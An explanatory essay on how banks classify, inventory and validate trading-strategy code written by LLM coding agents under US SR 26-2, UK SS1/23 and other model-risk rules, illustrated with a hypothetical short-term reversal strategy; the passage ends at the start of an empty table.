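# Validating trading code written by a language model under bank model-risk rules

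## What model-risk management asks for and how an LLM writes a trading strategy

Model risk is the possibility that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong, or because someone uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. Banks use such models to price loans, value securities, set aside capital and trade. Model-risk management means keeping a list of these models and having each one checked by people who did not build it and who have enough power to get it changed or withdrawn.

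A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text and code that produces text and code on request. A coding agent is an LLM that edits files, runs programs and tests, and revises its work over many steps. A bank developer can describe a trading strategy to a coding agent in a few sentences and get back the program, its tests and a document explaining the design. Supervisors wrote their rules on the assumption that the developer had chosen the data, the formula and the shortcuts, and could explain those choices to a checker. When a bank uses a coding agent, there is still a developer, but the agent makes many of these choices.

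### Model risk in the 2011 guidance

The field's basic text is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number on its covering letter. The Federal Reserve issued it on 4 April 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC had issued guidance on validating models in May 2000, and SR 11-7 was much wider, also covering how banks develop, use and govern them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A successor, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but the older document's terms are still in use.

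The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the document behind the letter, defines a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. A model has an input part that brings in data and assumptions, a processing part that turns them into estimates, and a reporting part that puts the estimates into a form the business can use. In a model for consumer loans, these might be an applicant's income and repayment history, an equation for the probability of default, and the score on a loan officer's screen.

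The agencies name two main causes of model risk. The first is fundamental error, which can enter at any point from design to implementation. Examples are a false theory, an unrepresentative sample, a numerical shortcut that reduces accuracy too much, a coding mistake and bad input data. The second cause is incorrect use. A trading desk may apply a sound model to a new product, or keep using it after markets have changed so much that its simplifications no longer hold. Reading the code can reveal errors but not misuse, because the code is the same whether or not it suits the market.

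The 2011 text divides validation into three elements. The first is evaluating conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data suit the model's purpose. The second is ongoing monitoring of the model in use, which includes process verification, a check that the code and data flows carry out the intended design. The third is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. One form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which the agencies restrict to a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Traders use "backtest" more loosely to mean any simulation of how a strategy would have traded on past data, whether or not the developer had already looked at that data.

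### Who does what

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives the clearest account of the roles in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. In the rulebook version, the PRA (2024) describes the developer as the person or team that designs, builds, tests and documents a model. The owner is the individual accountable for its development and use, and the user relies on its outputs to make business decisions. The owner can also be the developer or the user. The validator gives an objective opinion on whether the model is good enough for a particular use, so they should not have helped build it or have a stake in its approval.

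The US agencies also give internal audit a role. Auditors assess whether model-risk management works as a whole, without repeating the validators' work. They check whether the model inventory (the firm's record of its models, with their purposes, owners and limits) is complete, whether validations happen on time, and whether validators have the standing and the motive to report what they find. The agencies also say that a validator needs the developer's information but cannot treat the developer as an objective source or as the only source.

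All these definitions refer to people or teams. A coding agent may do most of a developer's designing, testing and documenting, but it cannot be held accountable for the result. The bank therefore still needs an accountable developer, a named employee who answers for the model regardless of who or what wrote its code.

Effective challenge is supposed to make the roles work together. The Federal Reserve and OCC define it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives to find fault when they work separately from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture support it. They need enough technical knowledge and modelling skill to do the analysis, and enough influence to get problems fixed, which comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation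 and senior management's backing. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea almost unchanged.

### What strategy code does

Strategy code turns market data into trading signals, positions and orders. A simple example is a short-term reversal strategy, which buys the stocks that have recently fallen most and sells the ones that have recently risen most.

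It is also an old finding. Jegadeesh reported in 1990 that a strategy based on the previous month's returns earned about 2% a month, and Lehmann reported the same year that last week's losers then beat last week's winners, according to the summary in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026). Lo and MacKinlay attributed a substantial part of the profit to some stocks moving ahead of others, and less to individual stocks bouncing back. But later work, including Nagel's in 2012, points to liquidity. A fund that must sell in a hurry pushes the price down, the buyer holds the unwanted shares for a while, and the price recovers as the market absorbs them.

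The code has five jobs. It first loads the data: prices, volumes, dividends, share splits and the list of stocks eligible to trade. From these it computes a signal, a number for each stock whose sign gives the direction of the bet. The simplest reversal signal takes a stock's recent return r, subtracts the average return r̄ of all the stocks, and flips the sign:

signal = −(r − r̄)

Position sizing then turns signals into dollar amounts. A common method is to divide each signal by the sum of all the signals' absolute values and multiply by the money available. Suppose three stocks returned −4%, +1% and +6% over the past week. The average is +1%, so the signals are +5, 0 and −5. With $10 million to invest, the code buys $5 million of the first stock and sells short $5 million of the third. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

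The order-placement code compares those targets with the bank's current holdings and sends orders for the difference at a chosen time and price. Limits can apply at any time. Typical limits are a cap on the holding in any single stock, a cap on total exposure, and a daily loss at which trading stops.

In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the data are the input part, and the signal and the sizing are the processing part. The reporting part fits awkwardly because a trading program can send an order before anyone reads its output, whereas a loan officer reads a score before deciding.

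A backtest runs the same logic over past data, with simulated trades in place of real orders. *BacktestBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs automate this work, describes it as building the signal exactly, pulling the right prices for the right stocks and dates, and writing code without errors. The backtest produces a series of returns, which traders usually summarize with a Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns, stated per year. A strategy that earns 7% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.7.

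### How a coding agent produces the code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The agent software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the LLM. If the LLM responds by requesting a tool call, such as running a program or reading a file, the software executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the LLM again. This repeats until the LLM responds with a message for the user and no tool call, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows too long for the LLM to take in, the software replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's documentation for a rival agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way.

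*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes how an agent writes a trading strategy. The developer first states a hypothesis in plain language. The agent splits the hypothesis into components, matches them to code templates and data interfaces, and generates a program. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm, and backtests it on historical data. The agent uses the result in its next attempt.

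The agent repeatedly tests and patches its code. A test is a small program that checks one behaviour of the main program, for instance that the purchases and short sales balance. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, finds the relevant file, edits it and runs the test again. The edits get smaller as the work goes on. In *SysTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which LLMs turn strategy descriptions into trading systems, the LLMs wrote shorter responses after the first draft because they were sending patches instead of whole programs.

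LLM agents that build a model can also document it, so the explanation of the model's design may come from an LLM too. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) presents a "crew" of agents that builds financial models and then documents them. A second crew handles model-risk management and includes an agent that checks whether the documentation complies.

### Where a person decides and where none does

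A developer who sends a request and waits for the answer has a say at some steps and none at others.

| Step | What the developer can decide | What the agent settles unless told otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The idea, the stocks, the target, how much the agent may do without asking | How to read anything the request leaves vague |
| Draft | Answers to questions, if the agent stops to ask | Formulas, default values, the handling of gaps in the data |
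| Run | Whether to approve each command, if the developer has kept that power | Which version to try next |
| Test | Any test the developer specifies | What the other tests cover |
| Patch | Whether to interrupt | What to change, and when the work is finished |
| Document | Whether to accept the text | Which reasons the text gives for the design |

There are some measurements of how people and LLMs divide work, though none for banks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are only a rough guide to what happens on a trading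 desk, because an LLM classified the decisions and the sessions cover every kind of work.

People choose the goals of a trading strategy and the agent chooses how to implement them, but many implementation choices are also economic assumptions. For example, the agent must decide how to treat a stock with no price on a given day and how far back a "recent" return should reach, and each decision assumes something about the market. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that such choices depend on the developer's experience and judgment, and that the quality of that judgment affects the amount of model risk.

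Developers can keep more control. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and a planning mode, in which it proposes changes without making any. In recent versions, however, interactive terminal sessions start in an automatic mode by default. According to Anthropic, a separate classifier then reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without consulting the user. The classifier would probably not flag a doubtful assumption in a formula.

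People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, when manual approval was still the default, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches.

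Some set-ups automate even the decision to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes goal-based loops, in which the user sets a condition and a maximum number of attempts. Each time the agent tries to finish, a second LLM checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met. For a trading strategy, the condition could be a target Sharpe ratio. Other loops start on a schedule or in response to an event, with no person present.

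### The LLM, the strategy and the code

AI engineers, bankers and programmers use "model" for three different objects. Engineers mean an LLM, bankers mean a trading strategy, and programmers mean the contents of a certain file.

When an LLM writes a trading strategy, the finished program may contain no LLM, only arithmetic on prices. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models but covers traditional quantitative ones, so it applies to such a program but not to the LLM that wrote it. Similarly, when validators use an AI agent to help them check a model, the guidance covers only the model under review, as *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out. The case is different when a bank uses an LLM as a model in its own right, as in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*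 (2025). Validators then have to examine the LLM's prompts, its robustness and whether it leaks sensitive data.

The model is the trading strategy, which consists of the claim that recent losers will outperform recent winners and the rules that turn that claim into positions. Someone could write the strategy as a page of formulas, without any code. The code implements those formulas and also handles tasks that aren't part of the strategy, such as connecting to a data feed or formatting an order.

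The LLM, the code and the strategy can each be faulty while the others are sound. A capable LLM can write flawless code for a strategy that makes no money, and the code for a good strategy can subtract the wrong average. The three also change at different times. When the vendor updates the LLM, the code in the bank's files stays the same, but the updated LLM will write the next patch.

### The worked example

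In a hypothetical case, a developer at a bank asks a coding agent for a short-term reversal strategy in 200 large US stocks. The agent tries 1,000 variants and returns about 600 lines of Python code, a test suite, a five-year backtest, and a model document that describes the strategy.

The backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.4. If the strategy's returns had a standard deviation of 10% a year, they would average 14% a year above the risk-free rate. The bank has not yet traded the strategy. The employee who typed the request is the accountable developer but wrote neither the code nor the document.

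## Deciding which rules apply to the code

A bank that receives 600 lines of trading code from a coding agent must first decide whether the program is a model, as supervisors define the term, or ordinary software. If it is a model, the bank enters it in the model inventory, and a validator examines the financial idea as well as the code. If it is ordinary software, the technology department tests it like any other program, and nobody has to check the financial idea, such as whether last week's losers recover. The classification depends on the country, the type of firm and, in the United States, a four-sentence footnote.

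### The US guidance since April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The same day, the OCC rescinded its own copy of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, along with the model-risk booklet of its *Comptroller's Handbook*, which had helped examiners and banks understand that guidance.

SR 11-7 had led banks to spend heavily on regular validation cycles, documentation standards and special departments, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). According to industry feedback and the OCC's own comments, the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

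The new text defines a model more narrowly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now use the word only for complex quantitative methods that draw on statistical, economic or financial theory and produce numerical estimates from input data. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, and it also covered methods based on mathematical theory. The new definition expressly excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software when no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use.

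The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks can normally rely on their own risk practices, unless they have many or complex models or activities outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that traded the reversal strategy would be doing something few community banks do, so the guidance could be relevant to it despite its size.

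SR 26-2 also has less force than bankers used to think SR 11-7 had. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. In US banking law, "unsafe or unsound" broadly means imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal losses. The law firm Davis Polk calls this footnote a backstop.

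Under the backstop, an examiner has to show that a bank's trading is dangerous. If a bank trades the reversal strategy with $10 million and never validates it, the missing validation report alone is not grounds for criticism. But if the bank lets dozens of unvalidated programs trade with a large part of its capital, the examiner can object to the danger without citing SR 26-2.

How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which the agencies base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk are generally more material. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it can simply identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it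 material. A $10 million reversal strategy at a very large bank might be immaterial.

But the agencies also want banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including the risk from several models that share assumptions, data or methods. Coding agents make this more pressing. If ten trading desks each ask the same agent for a small strategy, the agent may handle missing prices in the same questionable way in all of them. A bank that assessed each strategy separately could judge them all immaterial and miss the shared fault.

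### Whether the reversal strategy is a model

A bank that wanted to keep the strategy out of its inventory could argue that the signal is simple arithmetic and not complex. The agencies' wording gives this argument some support, because the condition about underlying theory most naturally applies to the exclusion of rule-based software. Simple arithmetic may therefore be excluded even if there is a theory behind it.

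By that argument, however, many credit scorecards would not be models either, since they only add up points for things like income and a clean repayment record. A scorecard is a model because its points were set by statistical work and their total is claimed to predict default. The reversal signal likewise predicts which stocks will do better than average, and the liquidity explanation of reversals supplies the financial theory.

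The agent tried 1,000 variants, and choosing among them by their past results is a statistical procedure, even if the chosen formula fits on one line. The look-back period, the choice of stocks and the treatment of gaps in the data all affect the estimate. A bank would therefore have good reason to classify the strategy as a model, although SR 26-2 gives banks more room to decide otherwise than SR 11-7 did.

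### A conventional strategy from an excluded tool

The guidance addresses AI in a footnote to its definition of a model. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tools, processes or systems that the guidance does not cover. They confirm that its principles apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models, and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so a neural network that forecasts stock returns stays in scope.

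A coding agent is clearly outside the scope of SR 26-2. But SR 26-2 has no provision for a conventional model written by an excluded tool, and a bank could read the footnote in two ways.

One reading is that the bank should judge the strategy without regard to who wrote it, because the definition depends only on what a method does with its inputs. The finished reversal program contains no LLM and always gives the same answer for the same prices. The agencies' reason for the exclusion does not apply either, since short-term reversal is hardly novel or rapidly evolving. SR 26-2 also covers vendor models, even when the vendor withholds the code, the data or the method. If a bank must understand and validate those models, it is hard to see why one written by a coding agent should be exempt.

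Another reading, which has some merit, is that the exclusion covers the tool's output as well as the tool. The agencies treat model development as an exercise of the developer's judgment. When an agent has made most of the choices, a bank might argue that the development process is itself an agentic AI system, a subject the agencies have postponed. The OCC's April bulletin lends this a little support, because it promises a later consultation on generative AI, agentic AI and "AI-based models". The agencies do not define the last phrase there, and someone could stretch it to cover models that AI has built.

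Extending the exclusion to code written by AI would have odd results. A bank could remove a model from the scope of SR 26-2 by having a coding agent retype it, even if every trade stayed the same. The bank would also need to decide how much AI involvement is enough, such as one patched line or a machine-written first draft that an employee later rewrote. With coding agents in everyday use, the exclusion would soon apply to many of the models the guidance was meant to cover, and the agencies' express statement that traditional models remain covered would mean little.

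Judging the strategy by what it is therefore fits the text better, though this is an interpretation on which no agency has ruled. Under this reading, SR 26-2 covers the reversal strategy, including the documentation and assessment of its key modelling choices. The agent's way of working is one of the "tools, processes, or systems" that the bank must govern by its own practices. The validator can ask why the program ignores stocks with missing prices, whether a person or the agent made that decision.

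Some designs combine a conventional model with generative or agentic AI. If the program sends each day's news to an LLM and adds the resulting score to the signal, the LLM is part of the strategy while it trades. The LLM falls outside SR 26-2, but the calculation that uses its score is still a conventional model, though with an unusual input. If the bank instead lets an agent rewrite the formula every night, each version would be a conventional model produced by an agentic process, and a validation of Monday's version would be of limited use by Friday. In both cases, a bank that applied SR 26-2 only to the conventional part would miss the most likely source of problems.

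### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework issued on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, mainly covers the tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines of superhuman ability. The term covers the technologies that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities.

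The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence is written for examiners. It creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it to find AI-specific points to raise within the existing risk categories, but should not treat AI as a separate category. Banks will probably still prepare for the questions examiners may draw from it.

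The OCC lists market activities among the uses the framework covers. According to a footnote, the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. So examiners may ask about a national bank's coding agent even though SR 26-2 does not apply to it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC still considers that some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating and monitoring generative AI. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use, the rate of change, how much the outputs vary, and reliance on third-party models that the vendor keeps updating. All of these factors matter for a coding agent, which can produce different programs from two identical requests.

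Under the framework, a bank may base an AI system's risk classification on what could go wrong, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

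In the worked example, the LLM is by far the most sophisticated part, but it cannot lose money directly if it can only edit files in a sandbox. The few lines that send orders to the exchange can lose money directly, so a bank might give the coding agent a low grade as a drafting assistant and the order-placing code a high one.

An agent that drafts code for a live trading strategy deserves more scrutiny than the same agent drafting a memo or slide show. Someone usually reads a drafted memo before an error in it does harm, whereas trading code may be checked only by a test that the same agent wrote. Morrison Foerster lists further factors that a bank may consider, including reversibility, provenance, and the system's interdependencies with others. Provenance and interdependency both suggest that a bank should consider the effects of the program when it grades the agent that wrote it. If the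 agent can also put its own patches into live trading, the grade should be higher still, because the agent then has some of the authority in the OCC's example.

The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and discloses that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. At the bank's trading desk, an AI system similarly drafts the code and an accountable person approves it.

### The UK's wider definition

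In Britain the main text is the PRA's supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which contains its model risk management principles. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms that have internal model approval. This approval lets a firm use its own models, instead of the regulator's standard method, to calculate the capital it must hold for credit, market or counterparty risk.

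SS1/23 applies only to firms with internal model approval, but its principles cover all the models those firms use to inform business decisions. A bank with approval only for a mortgage-risk model would therefore have to apply SS1/23 to its reversal strategy, while a UK bank without approval would not, even if it traded the identical program.

The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one. Under Principle 1.1(a), a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into "output" using theories, techniques and assumptions, which may be mathematical as well as statistical, economic or financial. The output may be quantitative or qualitative. The method need not be complex, and the output need not be an estimate. A list of positions to buy and sell is an output, so a bank cannot exclude a strategy from the definition by arguing that it produces trades and estimates nothing.

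Principle 1.1(b) extends to programs that are not models. If a deterministic method, such as a set of decision rules or an algorithm, is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the firm should consider whether to apply the relevant parts of its model-risk framework to it. Under Principle 1.1(c), the remaining deterministic methods should have sound and clearly documented management controls. A British bank that classifies its order-placing code as ordinary software therefore still has expectations to meet, though lighter ones than for a model, whereas SR 26-2 no longer applies to the code if an American bank classifies it that way.

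The PRA also expects firms to rate every model, but for complexity as well as materiality. For newer technologies, the complexity rating may also reflect how easily people can interpret and explain the model. Validators should reassess the ratings independently, which makes it harder for a trading desk to classify its own strategy as too small to matter.

The principles in SS1/23 are expectations, not rules. *PS6/23* explains that the PRA added the word "should" to the main principles to make this clear when it finalised the policy. But unlike the American guidance, SS1/23 does not rule out criticism for non-compliance. Firms must also identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk.

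The PRA made a minor amendment to the statement on 23 April 2026, after it had taken effect. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarifies that compliance with SS1/23 is not a condition for internal model approval, and that firms have 12 months to comply after they first receive that approval. The marked-up text in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changes only paragraph 1.9, so the definition of a model is the same as before. For a time, the online Rulebook carried only the earlier text. A notice in the Rulebook version of the PRA's *SS1/23*, viewed as at 5 August 2026, directs readers to the Bank of England's website for the revision.

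The same package also changed the statement on stress testing, so firms with internal model approval now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well. Vivian Lagan of the accounting firm Grant Thornton argues in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that this closed a gap dating from 2023. The change does not directly affect trading strategies, but it extended the PRA's model-risk principles in the same month that the American agencies narrowed theirs.

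It is less certain whether the coding agent itself counts as a model. SS1/23 covers models "regardless of technology", with no exclusion for generative AI. An LLM fits the wording of the definition because it is a statistical method that processes input data into output, and the output can be qualitative. A bank could argue that the LLM helps to write a model but does not itself inform business decisions, much like a compiler translating a programmer's code. That comparison is weak where the agent has chosen the look-back period or which stocks to exclude, because a compiler does not choose financial assumptions.

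If the LLM counts as a model, it is a vendor model, and the PRA expects firms to satisfy themselves that vendor models have been validated to the firms' own standards. This would be very hard for an LLM whose training data and internal workings the vendor keeps secret. The PRA also expects firms to validate their own use of a vendor's product, which is more practical. The bank could give the agent specifications with known correct answers and count its mistakes.

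The authorities are still working out how the principles in SS1/23 apply to AI systems. In its slides *AI roundtable Oct 2025* (2025), the Bank of England asked firms whether frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient for the risks of AI. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an expert group later discussed how SS1/23 applies to generative AI models, prompts and retrieval layers (the components that fetch documents for an LLM). Neither document settles the status of a coding agent under SS1/23.

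### Classifying the worked example

A bank gains little from validating only some parts of a strategy, because a sound signal can still lose money if positions are sized badly. But classifying each part separately shows where the two countries differ.

| Part of the example | SR 26-2 (United States) | SS1/23 (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Probably a model, because it makes a prediction that rests on financial theory. A bank could argue that it is simple arithmetic. | A model. |
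| Position sizing | Arithmetic if it only scales the signals to the money available. Part of a model if it uses an estimate of risk, such as forecast volatility. | Best treated as part of the model, because positions are an output. If the bank classifies it separately, Principle 1.1(b) or (c) applies. |
| Order placement | Ordinary software if it sends the difference between target and holding at a fixed time. A model if it predicts how its own orders will move the price. | Not a model in the simple form, but Principle 1.1(b) applies if it is complex and material. Otherwise it needs documented controls. |
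| Coding agent | Excluded as agentic AI. The bank's own governance applies, and OCC examiners may ask about it. | Unsettled. It fits the words of the definition, and the bank should at least validate its own use of the agent. |

Under the American rules, the classification of the sizing and order-placement code depends on details that the agent may have chosen. A developer who asks for "sensible position sizes" might receive a formula that simply divides by the total, or one that estimates each stock's volatility and gives more money to the less volatile ones. Only the second clearly applies a statistical theory. Because the same request can produce either formula, someone has to read the code before the bank can classify the program.

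A later patch can also change the classification. Replacing a fixed trading time with a forecast of market impact turns ordinary software into a model under SR 26-2, and the trading desk may not realize it.

### Canada, Singapore and firms outside bank guidance

International approaches to model and AI risk are diverging, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates. Canada's approach is closer to Britain's than to that of the United States. Its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a Canadian bank would find it hard to leave an LLM entirely outside its model-risk framework.

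The Monetary Authority of Singapore has instead written guidelines specifically on AI risk, which it released in draft for consultation in November 2025. The draft applies to financial institutions generally and covers generative AI and AI agents. Under this approach, whether the coding agent counts as a "model" matters less, because the use of AI is enough to bring it into scope.

The same program can be classified differently in each country where a bank operates. The bank could keep separate inventories, or apply the widest definition everywhere and accept some unnecessary work in New York. The widest definition seems more practical for code that desks in different countries share, since a London validator's findings will apply equally to the American copy.

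Many of the most active trading firms fall outside these model-risk rules. SR 26-2 addresses banking organizations under the three federal bank supervisors, which excludes independent hedge funds and proprietary trading firms that trade with their owners' money. SS1/23 also excludes such a firm, unless it is a large investment firm that the PRA has designated and it has internal model approval. Excluded firms must still obey market-conduct rules on algorithmic trading, but no bank supervisor expects them to have an independent validator.

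The same code can come back into scope because of who owns the firm that runs it or who uses it. A securities dealer that belongs to a US bank holding company is part of a group that the Federal Reserve supervises. If a hedge fund licenses its reversal strategy to a bank, the strategy becomes a vendor model for the bank, and SR 26-2 treats validating it as sound practice.

### The dispute over the US exclusion

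The agencies defend the exclusion by arguing that the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Chris Stanley summarises this position in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), but writes that banks still have an obligation to face the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

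American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. The article cites a finding that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The growth figure is a poor guide to model risk because it starts before most people had used generative AI and covers lawsuits of every kind.

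State attorneys general warned Congress in September 2026 that AI threatens the financial system, and they want lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participants from firms thought the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around the whole system. This supports the American view that extending the old methods to LLMs would have produced expectations that banks could not meet.

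The PRA, by contrast, left generative AI inside its principles. In *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor*, the two Bank of England deputy governors reported support for the PRA's framework and said that most participants did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules. Regulated firms have an obvious interest in saying so, but their response still suggests that a regulator can keep AI in scope without first writing detailed rules for it.

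The exclusion in SR 26-2 does less damage for AI-written trading code than its critics fear, provided that banks treat each strategy as a model, which it still is. A validator can still demand reasons for the strategy's design, but the evidence behind those reasons is a weak point. SR 26-2 sets no expectations for the agent's prompts, its discarded variants or the LLM version, and if a bank keeps none of these, it may be impossible to reconstruct why the program looks as it does.

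By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

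## Recording the strategy, the code and the coding agent

A bank uses its model inventory to plan validations and assess its total model risk. When a coding agent has written a strategy's code, the inventory entry also needs to record how the agent produced it. The developer cannot recover this later by repeating the request, because the agent may return a different program.

### What an entry holds

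In Principle 1.2 of SS1/23, the PRA expects a firm to keep information on every model that it uses, is developing or has decommissioned. This information covers the model's purpose, assumptions and limitations, validation findings, and the people responsible.

The purpose includes the product or portfolio, the intended use and a comparison with the actual use. It also includes the operating boundaries, which are the range of data that the developers used to estimate the model's parameters. Suppose the agent tuned the reversal strategy on five years of data in which the market never fell by more than 6% in a day. A 10% fall would be outside the boundaries, and the firm should assume that model risk is higher there.

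Under limitations, a firm lists the risks the model does not capture and any weaknesses in its data. The validation findings show whether the model works properly, when someone last updated that judgment, and which repairs are outstanding. The entry also gives the validators' names, the date of the last validation and the frequency of future ones. The model's owner is accountable for keeping the entry accurate.

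The PRA also wants the inventory to include any adjustments developers make to compensate for weak data or a weak method, and the reasons for them. A coding agent routinely makes such adjustments without labelling them, for example by skipping a stock that has no price that day.

The 2011 US guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also published, had a similar list but added the sources of a model's inputs, any exceptions to bank policy, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variation that needed its own validation got its own entry, cross-referenced to the others. By that test, the agent's 1,000 variants do not each need an entry, because the bank intends to use only one of them, but a later patch to the signal might need its own.

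SR 26-2 has no such list. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC call a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and consider an inventory effective if it has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks. They no longer mention retired models. A US bank can therefore decide what to record. But the agencies also write that a model's inherent risk rises with the number of assumptions behind it, and a bank that kept no record of the agent's choices would struggle to count those assumptions.

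### Tiers

Firms sort their models into tiers to decide which ones to validate first and how thoroughly. Under SS1/23, a model's tier combines its ratings for materiality and complexity. Firms judge materiality by size and purpose, as under SR 26-2, and also consider the possible effect on their solvency. Complexity depends on the input data, the method and its assumptions, the implementation, and how often the firm uses the model.

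A model's risk tier can determine whether anyone checks it. In a survey by the financial-industry association ProSight (2026), more than 75% of institutions reviewed their top-tier models every year, while about 30% did not validate their lowest-risk models.

A reversal strategy with a one-line formula is more complex than the formula suggests, because most of the program is other code. A language model wrote that code, and it contains assumptions that no employee chose. Both facts count towards complexity. At a large bank, a $10 million strategy has low materiality, so this one could easily be placed in the bottom tier if its complexity were judged by the formula alone. It would be reasonable to place it one tier higher until a person has confirmed the assumptions.

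### What the usual fields leave out

A standard entry names the accountable developer but has no field for how an agent produced the code. The PRA expects documentation that would let an independent expert replicate a model's parameter estimates. If the agent chose the look-back period by trying 1,000 variants, the expert needs a record of that search. The bank can add the following fields, each needed for a later check.

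| Field | What to keep | Check that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
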